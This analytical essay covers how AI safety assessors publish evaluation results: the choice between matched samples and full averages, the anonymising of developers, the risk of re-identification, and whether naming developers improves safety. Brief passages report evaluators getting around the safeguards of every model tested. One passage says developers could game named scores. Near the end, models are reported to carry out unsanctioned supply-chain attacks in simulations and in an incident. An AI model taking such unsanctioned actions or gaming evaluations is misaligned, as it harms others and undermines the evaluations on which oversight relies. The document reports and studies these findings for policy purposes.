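The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, has dealt with this problem for years. Twice a year it collects data on how well banks could withstand losses and withdrawals. Its *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) covers 150 banks and uses confidential data that banks and their national supervisors submit voluntarily, though some countries make the collection mandatory.

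The Committee publishes many of its figures in two versions. The "unbalanced" data set contains every bank that reported on a given date. The "balanced" data set is a matched sample, which the Committee uses for most charts of change over time. In several of these charts it also converts past figures at current exchange rates, so that a fall in the dollar doesn't look like a change in banks' capital.

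The table below compares the two versions for two measures. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR) compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with the money it could lose in a month of stress. The Net Stable Funding Ratio (NSFR) compares a bank's long-term funding with the amount it needs. Both should be at least 100%. "Large banks" here means internationally active banks with more than €3 billion of core capital.

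| Average, December 2024 to June 2025 | All reporting banks | Matched sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSFR, large banks | 122.8% to 123.8% | 122.3% to 122.1% |
| NSFR, other banks | 135.1% to 134.2% | 138.2% to 138.3% |
| LCR, large banks | 134.1% to 135.0% | 133.4% to 134.5% |
| LCR, other banks | 200.3% to 191.6% | 187.6% to 186.7% |

The NSFR moves in opposite directions in the two versions for both groups of banks, but the differences are too small to change a policy. The difference is larger in the last row, where the average LCR of the smaller banks fell by almost nine points among all reporting banks but by less than one point in the matched sample. Nearly all of the fall therefore seems to have come from changes in who reported.

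Even the Committee doesn't always put the matched figure first. In its opening summary, it reports that the large banks' NSFR rose slightly because their funding had grown relative to their needs. The matched sample, several pages later, shows a slight fall.

The Basel Committee's count of large banks also fell, from 116 in the previous exercise to 101. The Committee doesn't explain why in the newer report, and the net figure doesn't show how many banks left and how many joined. The combined assets of the 29 most important global banks rose by about 5%, while those of the other large banks fell by 28%. Exchange rates may account for some of that, but banks rarely shrink so much in six months, which suggests that the change in contributors affected the totals.

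The figures on banks that fell short have a more worrying gap. In December 2024, three banks had an LCR below 100%, with a combined shortfall of €18.3 billion. In June 2025 there were none, and the Committee wrote in a heading that all banks exceeded the threshold. But the matched samples show no shortfall on either date, so the three banks were never in them. Readers can't tell whether those banks fixed the problem or stopped reporting, and the difference would matter a great deal to a supervisor. The Committee could have settled this with one sentence stating how many of the three were now above the threshold and how many no longer reported.

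A newer edition, *Basileia III* (Teixeira Alves, 2026), reports that the large banks' main capital ratio was 13.9% at the end of 2025, the same as in December 2024 and June 2025. These three identical averages don't establish stability on their own, because they don't show whether the same banks contributed to each one.

The Committee can publish both versions safely because it has many contributors. Subtracting one average from the other gives, at most, an average for all the banks that joined or left. With only four AI developers, the same subtraction gives one company's figure. An AI assessor therefore usually has to choose between the full average and the matched sample, and should choose the matched sample if it wants to show a trend.

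### The UK trends report and its best-so-far lines

The UK AI Security Institute avoids averages across developers in much of its work on trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. Until then, the Institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents aggregated results without labelling models or companies, and states that it does not aim to compare developers.

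Many of its charts use a line that shows, at each date, the highest score of any tested model released by then. The line steps up when a new model beats the record, and new models that score lower don't change it.

A line that tracks the best result so far can never fall, so it won't show a false decline when a developer leaves or many weak models are added. It also suits dangerous capabilities, because one widely available model that can help someone break into computer networks is a risk even if ten others can't. For example, the AI Security Institute found that the most advanced models almost never completed hour-long software tasks in late 2023 but did so more than 40% of the time by mid-2025, which is good evidence that the frontier moved quickly.

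The line still depends on which models the institute can test. If a developer withholds its most capable model, the line is too low, and nothing on the chart shows this. The line also depends on how many models are tested. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best of three models would average 75% and the best of nine would average 90%. An assessor that tests more models each year could therefore see its line rise even if models in general had not improved. This no doubt matters less here than the size of the gains, since the tasks went from nearly impossible to routine. Still, a count of the models tested in each period would let readers judge the effect.

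The plotted dates can cause a smaller error in the other direction. The institute plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later and possibly better version. Some early points may therefore be too high, which would make progress look slower than it was.

The line does not show how far behind the other developers are. A record of 50% is compatible with every company scoring close to 50%, or with one company at 50% and the rest at 5%. The institute's wording doesn't always make this clear. Its cybersecurity chapter says that the *best* models complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, but the executive summary says "AI models", which a hurried reader could take to mean an average across the industry. The government's description, in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), is broader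 still: a clear picture of what frontier AI systems can and cannot do.

For safeguards, the least protected models are the main concern, because someone who wants help with a crime will look for the model that is easiest to fool. A best-so-far line for the invented table would fall from 10% to 8% and look like progress. It would stay at 8% even if every developer's failure rate then rose to 50%. The institute instead compares pairs of unnamed systems and warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), so readers can't assume that the most capable models are also the best protected.

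The institute does describe the laggards in a few places, without naming them. It reports that every frontier model it now tests beats human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that it found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Because these findings cover every system, readers learn something about the weakest contributor as well as the strongest. When a finding doesn't hold for every developer, an assessor could report how many have reached the level the leader was at a year earlier.

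### What the institute has published since

The AI Security Institute said it would publish regular editions, but its home page still linked to the first in October, and no second one had appeared by early December 2026. The institute has instead published shorter updates on cybersecurity that name the models.

In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated how quickly the length of the tasks that models can complete was growing. It measured length by the time a human expert would need, and fitted a curve to the most capable models at each date. The length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two new models then exceeded that trend. To check whether the estimate depended on any single model, the institute recalculated it with each model left out in turn. The doubling time before the two new models stayed between 4.1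 and 5.0 months.

Assessors could run the same check on confidential averages. In the invented table, the average falls by 8 points if we leave out A, B or C, by 1 point if we leave out E, and not at all if we leave out D. An improvement that disappears when one developer is left out is a poor basis for a headline. Publishing these figures is risky, though, because a reader who guesses that the zero comes from leaving out D can work out that the other three averaged 20% in year 1, and so that D had 40%. It is safer to state only whether the conclusion holds whichever developer is left out.

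The AI Security Institute's July update, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comes closer to measuring laggards. The institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. But the institute chose the two models it reports on because they were candidates to lead the open-weight field, so the result leaves out weaker open models and closed developers that have fallen behind.

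In that update, the institute also had to keep its tests consistent, since changing the tasks can change the trend. It used only 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new results with old ones. This is a matched sample of tasks instead of developers, and it has a similar drawback. Only 8 of the 70 tasks are expert-level, and fixed tests become less informative as models improve. In May, the newest models were already completing almost all of the institute's longest tasks. The institute therefore repeated the July comparison with all 96 tasks and a larger computing budget, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before.

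## Unnamed developers and how they are identified

When an assessor has too few contributors to publish an average safely, it can publish each developer's result without the name. Readers can then see how much the results differ, including the worst result, which an average would hide. However, if other details in the report fit only one company, readers may be able to work out which developer an unnamed result belongs to. This is called re-identification.

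### Missing names, pseudonyms and anonymity

Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define anonymity in a way that makes a developer anonymous if readers can't pick it out from a set of possible developers, called the anonymity set. Removing a developer's name is therefore enough only if the remaining description fits several developers. In year 1 of the invented table, "One model helped with 40% of harmful requests" could describe any of the four developers, but "The only model with open weights helped with 40% of harmful requests" fits only one of them.

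A pseudonym is an identifier other than the real name, such as "Developer Red". It reveals no more than a blank would if the assessor uses it for a single result, but readers can connect results that share a pseudonym. Suppose the assessor publishes the year 1 table with colours in place of the letters. Readers learn that the developer with the lowest failure rate also had the most incidents, which is worth knowing. But if a lawsuit later reveals that A had 60 incidents, readers can work out that A's failure rate was 10%. They could not do this if the assessor had published separate lists of failure rates and incident counts, each sorted by size.

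Giving each developer the same colour every year would also prevent the false impression of progress that the averages gave. Readers would see that three developers got worse by four points each, one left and a new one joined. But anyone who knew that D had left could then tell that the 40% was D's.

The pseudonym should be random. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a sequence number can reveal when it was issued. "Developer 1" is a poor choice if the assessor numbered the companies alphabetically or in the order they signed up.

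Anonymity also depends on who is reading, and it weakens over time. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an attacker forgets nothing, so the set of candidates for a given result can shrink but can't grow. A company that enters the market next year doesn't help hide the companies in last year's report. Counting candidates can also overstate the protection. If readers are 90% sure that a result belongs to D, the existence of three other candidates hardly helps D.

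### k-anonymity and its weakness

Computer scientists have a standard way to measure this kind of protection, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney described in 1998. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) showed why it was necessary. A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees had given researchers, and sold to industry, the medical records of about 135,000 employees and their families, which it believed were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived, for $20. Six people on the list had Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his postal district. The medical records also included date of birth, sex and postal district, so Sweeney could tell which were his.

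Quasi-identifiers are details like these, which also appear in outside sources and can together identify someone. A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* rows, so anyone who looks up a person in the table by those details finds at least *k* matching rows.

An assessor with four developers can divide them into two pairs at most if *k* is 2, and can't divide them at all if *k* is 3, since any split would leave a group of one or two. Pairs don't protect the developers from each other, because each developer recognises its own row and knows whose the other one must be. To prevent this, the assessor has to leave out every detail that would separate the four into groups.

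Even a large *k* doesn't protect people if everyone in the group has the same secret. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital table in which each patient shares their age range, postal area and other details with at least three others. Alice knows that her neighbour Bob is in the table and which group of four he belongs to. All four have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. They estimate that if 60,000 records were divided into groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses, about one group in 81 would have a single diagnosis throughout, exposing some 740 people.

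The problem is much worse for AI developers, because they tend to share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of four developers has a 90% chance of failing a test, independently of the others. There is a 66% chance that all four fail, and if they do, anyone who knows who took part knows every result. Results that are similar but not identical also reveal something. If readers know that C and D are behind the unnamed rates of 30% and 40%, they know that each developer's rate is at least 30%.

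Machanavajjhala and colleagues also describe how outside knowledge can rule out some of the values in a group. Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain a good mix of sensitive values. That makes sense for patients, but it would prevent an assessor from reporting that every developer failed, which may be its most important finding. The assessor would do better to have the developers agree, before testing starts, that it may publish findings that apply to all of them.

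### Linking a result to a company

A reader can try to identify an unnamed developer by listing the developers that may have taken part and crossing off those that don't fit. This list is often easy to draw up. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft on its blog, and has written there about its work with Anthropic and OpenAI. But an assessor can test released models without a partnership, so a list drawn from such posts may be incomplete.

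A model's release date can considerably narrow the list of possible developers, because companies announce their models publicly and only a few leading ones appear in any month. The AI Security Institute left models unlabelled in its trends report but plotted them by release date. Giving only the half-year would leave more candidates but make the trend less precise.

Whether a model has open or closed weights is also public. Developers are split unevenly between the two, so the statement "one of the models had open weights" can identify a company in some years but not in others.

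Public benchmark scores are a subtler clue. One of the AI Security Institute's charts shows unnamed models' scores on GPQA, a public test of scientific knowledge, alongside how easily attacks on each model succeed. Developers often publish their own GPQA scores, which a reader can compare with the points on the chart. The match will be rough because scores depend on the test setup, but it may be enough for a shortlist. The institute could have reported the lack of a relationship between the two measures without showing individual points.

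Quoting a model's output is now more likely to reveal who developed it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without web search or a list of candidates. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a trained classifier did less well on research abstracts that models had only polished. It distinguished four model families about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and pairs of models 80–90% of the time. A model that polishes someone else's text probably leaves less of its own style in it, and a one-line quotation would contain less evidence of its source than a whole story. Still, an assessor that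 prints a page of output from one of the three largest developers should assume that readers can identify the developer.

Desai and colleagues found that models usually attributed text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. So if an assessor quoted Kimi K3 without naming it, readers might wrongly blame Anthropic.

Quoting a developer's staff carries a similar risk. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews from a machine learning conference. A passage from an internal memo could therefore identify a well-published researcher, and through them their employer. The assessor can avoid much of this risk by describing outputs and memos in its own words.

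### Two clues that leave one candidate

Clues that are harmless separately can identify a developer together. Suppose that the public knows the following about the four developers in year 1:

| Developer | Weights | Model released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Closed | March |
| B | Closed | September |
| C | Open | March |
| D | Open | September |

The assessor writes in its chapter on safeguards that a model with open weights had a failure rate of 40%, which fits developers C and D. A chart in another chapter has an unlabelled point at 40% for a model released in September, which fits developers B and D. Only D fits both, so a reader who matches the two 40% figures can identify it.

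Readers can combine the two statements because 40% appears in both. Sweeney calls this a complementary release attack. Two tables can each be *k*-anonymous and still reveal people's identities when someone joins them on a shared column. The assessor could have broken the link by leaving the figure out of one chapter. Sweeney also warns about the order of rows. If two tables list the developers in the same order, readers can match them line by line even if the tables share no figures.

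If each clue rules out half of the remaining candidates, two clues are enough to identify one developer among four, and four clues are enough for one among 16. The assessor should therefore count how many developers fit all its statements about a result, including those in earlier reports. It could also give the draft to someone who follows the industry but hasn't seen the evidence, and ask them to guess the developer. A confident wrong guess is a warning too, because the public might make the same mistake.

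Competitors have already identified unnamed developers in public. Some developers have tested unreleased models under aliases on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 64 of these private models to ten developers, including 27 to Meta, though 14 models remained unidentified. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the site. Unlike readers of an assessor's report, the researchers could put questions to the hidden models, so the case mainly shows that an alias gives weak protection when outsiders can test the model behind it.

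### Identification by exclusion

A reader can also identify an unnamed developer by ruling out the others. Suppose a journalist asks an evaluator which of four companies has given it an unreleased model. If the evaluator truthfully answers "no" for A, B and C and "no comment" for D, the journalist knows that it is D.

In a February 2026 description of its confidentiality rules, METR lists confirming that it *doesn't* have access to something among the easy mistakes for staff to make, because this reveals information by exclusion. The safe reply is to refuse to answer such questions even when the honest answer is a harmless "no". METR gives its staff standard responses to sensitive questions and has new employees practise them in mock interviews.

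METR also asks staff to avoid sweeping remarks outside official communication, such as that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. From someone with access to unreleased models, such a remark could reveal something about all of them. Staff may still compare companies using public information, if they make clear that they are relying on it.

METR internally sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. Each non-public model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and staff speak of the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone present knows which company it is. The codenames limit the damage if someone overhears a conversation or a document leaks, but they wouldn't hide a developer's identity in a published report full of dates and scores.

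An assessor can control what its own staff say more easily than what developers say. After a report that one unnamed developer did badly, each of the others has good reason to deny that it was the one. If the report covered four developers and three deny it, readers can identify the fourth. The developer responsible could also issue a false denial, which the assessor couldn't correct without breaking its promise of anonymity. Even if the assessor only clears a company that the press has wrongly accused, it leaves readers with fewer candidates. The assessor should therefore ask all contributors to agree in advance not to comment on which developer an unnamed result refers to.

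### The colour names of May 2024

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024). It labelled five models from major labs Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and used the same colours throughout, so a reader can follow one model from test to test.

Green, for example, did slightly worse than human experts on chemistry and biology questions. It completed less than 10% of the short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20–40%. When AISI asked the models harmful questions without trying to get around their safeguards, most rarely helped, but Green helped with up to 28% of one set. Readers can therefore see that Green was less capable than Purple and Blue at the software tasks but more likely to help with harmful requests, which separate lists of results would not have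 shown. The combination matters because a capable model with weak safeguards is more dangerous than a less capable one.

The colours concealed the companies' names and which model versions AISI had tested. Outsiders could not tell whether these were the latest versions, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). However, AISI's *Fourth progress report* states that AISI ran the tests in April 2024 on publicly available models, which limits the candidates to those on the market that month.

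Some of the tests were also public, including HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 95 cybersecurity exercises written for students. A rival could have run them on the models then available and looked for similar results. The results would not have matched exactly, because AISI used its own software and grading. But if the rival had identified the model behind a colour from these tests, it would have had all of that model's results, including those on AISI's private questions, which it couldn't have obtained by testing the model itself.

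The developers could identify the models more easily than other readers, because AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. A developer that recognised its own colour had only four left to identify.

AISI could have used new pseudonyms for each group of tests and described any important connections between their results in words, such as whether the model most likely to comply with harmful requests was also one of the most capable. Readers would have learned the main point without getting a full profile of every model, but they could not have looked for connections that AISI had not mentioned.

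### The two unnamed systems of December 2025

The AI Security Institute revealed much less about individual models in its trends report. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of another released six months later. The institute called the two systems Model A and Model B. A chart on persuasion in the same report also has Models A, B and C, but neither caption connects the two sets of letters, so the same letter may refer to different models.

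The comparison left out the companies' names, the exact release dates and how capable the two systems were. Its main clue was the six-month gap between the releases. This is weaker than an exact date, which would have identified a system immediately. If leading developers had released one system every three months for two years, there would be eight systems and 28 possible pairs, six of them six months apart.

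The institute is less careful in the surrounding text. Just before the comparison, it credits recent progress to new safeguards at several companies and names two of them as examples. This doesn't establish that either company made Model A or Model B, but it could lead readers to think so. An assessor should keep named examples well away from results about unnamed developers.

Readers also can't tell whether the two systems came from the same developer. If they did, that company greatly improved its protection in half a year. If not, the comparison may show only that one company took more care than another. This is quite plausible, because the institute also found that the protections on some very recent systems failed against basic attempts, while others held for many hours. Stating whether one developer made both systems would have settled the question, but it would also have given readers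 another clue to who the developers were.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also includes the institute's finding that it could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, and adds that protection varies across companies. Leaving out the names in a finding like this protects nobody, because anyone who knows that the institute tested a system's safeguards also knows that it got around them, just as Alice knew Bob's diagnosis.

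The disclosure does fairly little harm, though. It doesn't rank the companies, so none of them can use it against a competitor, and it doesn't describe a method an attacker could use. A legislator learns from it that choosing a different supplier won't remove the problem.

Later publications can expose results that were safely anonymous when they appeared. The institute now names the models in many of its updates, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. If it published a named figure for a system it had earlier left unnamed, readers could match the two figures.

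## Should the developers be named?

Keeping developers anonymous takes an assessor a lot of work, and it often fails because there are so few frontier developers. The assessor could avoid this work by publishing their names. Whether naming them would make AI safer depends on how they react to bad publicity and how much evidence they would withhold to avoid it.

The argument for naming rests on four premises, each of which is open to an objection:

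| Premise | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| Customers, investors and regulators act on names. | They may not notice, or may find it too hard to switch to another supplier. |
| Developers respond to that pressure. | They may attack the report instead, or shrug it off if their competitors did no better. |
| Their response makes models safer. | They may improve the score and leave the danger as it was. |
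| The gain outweighs the evidence lost when developers stop sharing. | An assessor that loses its evidence has nothing to attach a name to. |

Researchers know much more about how organisations respond to publicity than about what evidence they withhold because of it.

### Why silence looks like bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it, because buyers draw conclusions when a seller discloses nothing.

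Suppose buyers know that the four developers in year 1 of the invented table had failure rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, but not which developer had which rate. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 25% from each. A then gains by publishing its 10%. Buyers now expect an average of 30% from the other three, so B gains by publishing its 20%. Buyers then expect 35% from C and D, so C gains by publishing its 30%. Only D stays silent, and buyers can tell that its rate is 40%. Economists call this process unravelling.

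It works fully only if buyers can trust the published results, publishing costs nothing, and everyone knows that the sellers have results to publish. Suppose that failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that publishing costs a developer as much as a failure rate *c* points higher would. If every developer with a rate above *t* stays silent, buyers expect (*t* + 100)/2 from a silent one. A developer whose rate is exactly *t* is indifferent when

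(*t* + 100)/2 − *t* = *c*, so *t* = 100 − 2*c*

If the penalty for disclosure is 5 points, only developers with failure rates above 90% stay silent. Raising it to 20 points leads all developers with rates above 60% to stay silent.

Developers can also hide bad results more easily when buyers don't know who has run the test. Suppose publishing is free, but buyers believe that one developer in four has no result. Developers with rates above 67% can then stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no result, and buyers expect them to average 50%. The other half are hiding results that average 83%. Buyers therefore expect 67% from any silent developer, so a developer with a worse result gains by staying silent. An assessor can prevent this by announcing which developers it has tested, and for what.

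Anonymity stops the process at the start. If the assessor publishes the four rates without names, buyers again expect 25% from each developer, so D looks 15 points better than it is and A looks 15 points worse. A could reveal that the 10% rate is its own, but the assessor has to forbid such claims to protect the others, so A can't benefit from its better safeguards.

### Hospitals in Wisconsin

In 2001 a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, published a comparison of deaths and complications at 24 named hospitals. It listed the best hospitals first and was distributed with the local newspaper. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these hospitals with the state's other general hospitals. The researchers chose at random which of those would get their own results in a private report and which would get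 none. After about nine months, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement activities in obstetrics, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low-scoring hospitals working to reduce haemorrhage after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The private reports gave hospitals as much information about their own obstetric results as the public report did, so better information can't explain the gap between the first two columns. But the data on hospitals' efforts came from the hospitals themselves, and the second row covers only 34 of them. The 24 hospitals in the public report were not chosen at random. They resembled the others in size and past performance, but they may have been more used to pressure from local employers.

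*Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) found that results had also improved two years after the report. Only one of the eight publicly reported hospitals with poor obstetric scores still had poor scores, compared with two-thirds of those with private reports. But when the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, public reporting did no better than private reporting. This was mainly because one large hospital in the public report had got worse, and without it the public group was ahead again. Private reports also beat no report in this analysis, so the case for naming over confidential feedback is weaker than the eight hospitals alone suggest.

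Patients did not leave the low-rated hospitals. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so switching hospitals would have meant switching doctors. But some people remembered the ratings. Before the report, 40% of those surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Soon afterwards, 63% of those who had come across it could. Two years later the figure was 46%, but only 14% of those surveyed then had come across the report. The hospitals seem to have acted to protect their reputations rather than their sales. The same could happen in AI, where a company that has built its products around one model can't easily change supplier.

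The publicity also made hospitals hostile. Staff at hospitals whose results were published rated the validity of the data at 2.1 out of 5, against 2.6 at hospitals with private reports, and staff at the worst performers were the most negative. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards in eleven communities and found that conflicts between employers and hospitals, including over whether to publish, had weakened some of the report cards. In Wisconsin the hospitals could complain but could not withdraw, because the ratings used records that the state already held.

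### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Publishing one company's name can also change how others behave. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces with penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off as a natural experiment, since workplaces just above and just below it are much alike.

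Johnson's 2017 working paper of the same title shows how the calculation works. When a workplace had a penalty just above the cut-off, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations at others in the same sector within 5 km. But regional offices didn't always follow the rule, and crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of an actual press release was therefore about

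0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Comparable workplaces near a facility just below the line averaged 2.4 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. Serious accidents fell as well.

In the published article, Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. The working paper counted only workplaces within 5 km and estimated 40 or more. Johnson told the magazine Safety+Health in *Regulation by Shaming* that inspectors visit about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 km after a release, which makes the larger figure easier to believe.

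Workplaces in other sectors did not improve at any distance, and neither did those in areas with weak unions, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Naming a company seems to matter when someone can use the information to make demands of it. In AI, that could be a large customer, a regulator or the developer's own researchers, who have leverage because competitors would hire them.

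Johnson compared named press releases with no press release, so he could not measure the effect of an anonymous one. Managers may have reacted partly to the news that OSHA was issuing large fines. He doubts this because the publicised workplaces also seem to have improved, and they already knew about the fines. However, he had few of these workplaces to study.

A government can also abandon the policy abruptly. Humber (2025) reported in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* that the releases stopped in January 2025. OSHA has since named employers again on its *News Releases* page, including a biofuel company cited after a deadly explosion in July 2025.

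### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

The strongest evidence that naming can backfire comes from heart surgery. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass operations, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who examine a patient learn more than the database records, and they can turn away patients who are likely to die.

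*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends among elderly patients in these two states with trends elsewhere. Deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, so the report cards were a success if judged by these patients alone. But these patients were now 4–5% less ill, measured by their hospital use in the previous year.

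The researchers therefore also looked at everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons can't select. Among those who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. They also found some benefit, because teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years. They had no data on whether better surgeons gained ground later.

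A developer could improve its named score in similar ways. D could train its model to refuse the assessor's particular requests, cutting its failure rate from 40% to 10% without making the model any safer against other requests. It could also block whole subjects, which would lower the failure rate, but biologists with legitimate questions would lose a useful tool, much as the sickest patients lost their surgeons. The assessor can guard against both by keeping its requests secret, replacing them regularly and checking how often models refuse harmless questions.

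Dranove and colleagues also point out that a surgeon may fear bad luck, because a few chance deaths can ruin a reputation. Chance affects AI rankings too. If the assessor draws only 100 requests for each model from a large pool, there is roughly a 7% chance that C, with a true rate of 30%, will look worse than D, with a true rate of 40%. With 1,000 requests for each model, the risk is negligible. An assessor that publishes names needs more precise results than one that publishes an average, because a mistake can harm a particular company.

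### What pilots report in confidence

Aviation offers the best-known case for confidentiality. In December 1974 an airline crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the airline whose plane crashed never received the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976.

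Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts can phone the sender with questions before they remove the identifying details, including the airline's name. They publish many of the reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator may not use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

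People have filed well over a million reports, many about mistakes that nobody else would have noticed. This is good evidence that people will share damaging information when they can do so safely, but nobody has run an experiment to measure how many accidents the reports prevented. For some people, the waiver no doubt mattered more than the confidentiality. There are also too few frontier developers for one to go unrecognised as a pilot can among many thousands.

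After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and names the airline. Nobody can hide a crash, so investigators lose little evidence by naming the airline. But a near miss may be known only to the crew, and confidentiality encourages them to report it.

The hospital and workplace studies also used evidence that the organisations could not withhold in response to bad publicity: state records, government inspections and Medicare claims. These studies therefore can't show whether naming developers is worth the evidence an AI assessor would lose by doing so.

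A rough calculation shows how much evidence an assessor could lose before naming developers became worse than telling them privately. Suppose that 88% of developers fix a fault if the assessor names them and 27% do if it tells them privately, as Wisconsin hospitals did with haemorrhage. If developers reveal 100 faults in confidence, they fix 27. With naming, they need to reveal only 31 to fix the same number, because 88% of 31 is about 27. Naming would then be better unless it cut the supply of evidence by more than two-thirds. Hospitals may be a poor guide to AI companies, though, and developers would probably hide the worst faults first.

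The case for naming developers is strongest where the assessor could have obtained the evidence without their help. An assessor can run its own tests on a released model, so it loses nothing by naming the developer. But it depends on developers for access to internal models and incident logs, and a single developer can withhold everything it has. It is quite possible that the assessor would lose two-thirds or more of this evidence by naming them.

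### The face analysis audits

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is an early example of an AI audit that named the developers and had a follow-up. It tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and showed that they made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested programs from two companies outside the first audit. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

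This comparison can't separate the effect of naming from the effect of testing, though it is often taken as proof that naming works. According to Communications of the ACM, the original study did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they had not received the same bad results under a promise of anonymity. The other three companies may have improved because of the publicity, or just because someone had shown them the fault. Amazon and Kairos also had no earlier score, so nobody can tell whether they had improved.

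The audit answers one objection to naming. The researchers had no power over the three companies, yet all three made large changes quickly. The companies also couldn't avoid a second audit by refusing to cooperate, because the researchers could test the products on the market.

### Named evaluations and safety grades

The UK's AISI has moved some way towards naming developers. Its May 2024 results were colour-coded, but in November 2024 it and its US counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December one of OpenAI's o1. AISI named more models in 2026, reporting, for example, that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models.

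These results concern what models can do, and a developer may welcome a government finding that its model is among the strongest, even at hacking. The results therefore don't show that developers would accept being named beside failures. AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra is less flattering. AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, AISI also examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack in an incident at the institute.

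AISI's headline comparison for GPT-6 Astra was with OpenAI's earlier models. This helps readers judge whether the company is getting better or worse, and gives competitors less to advertise with than a ranking would.

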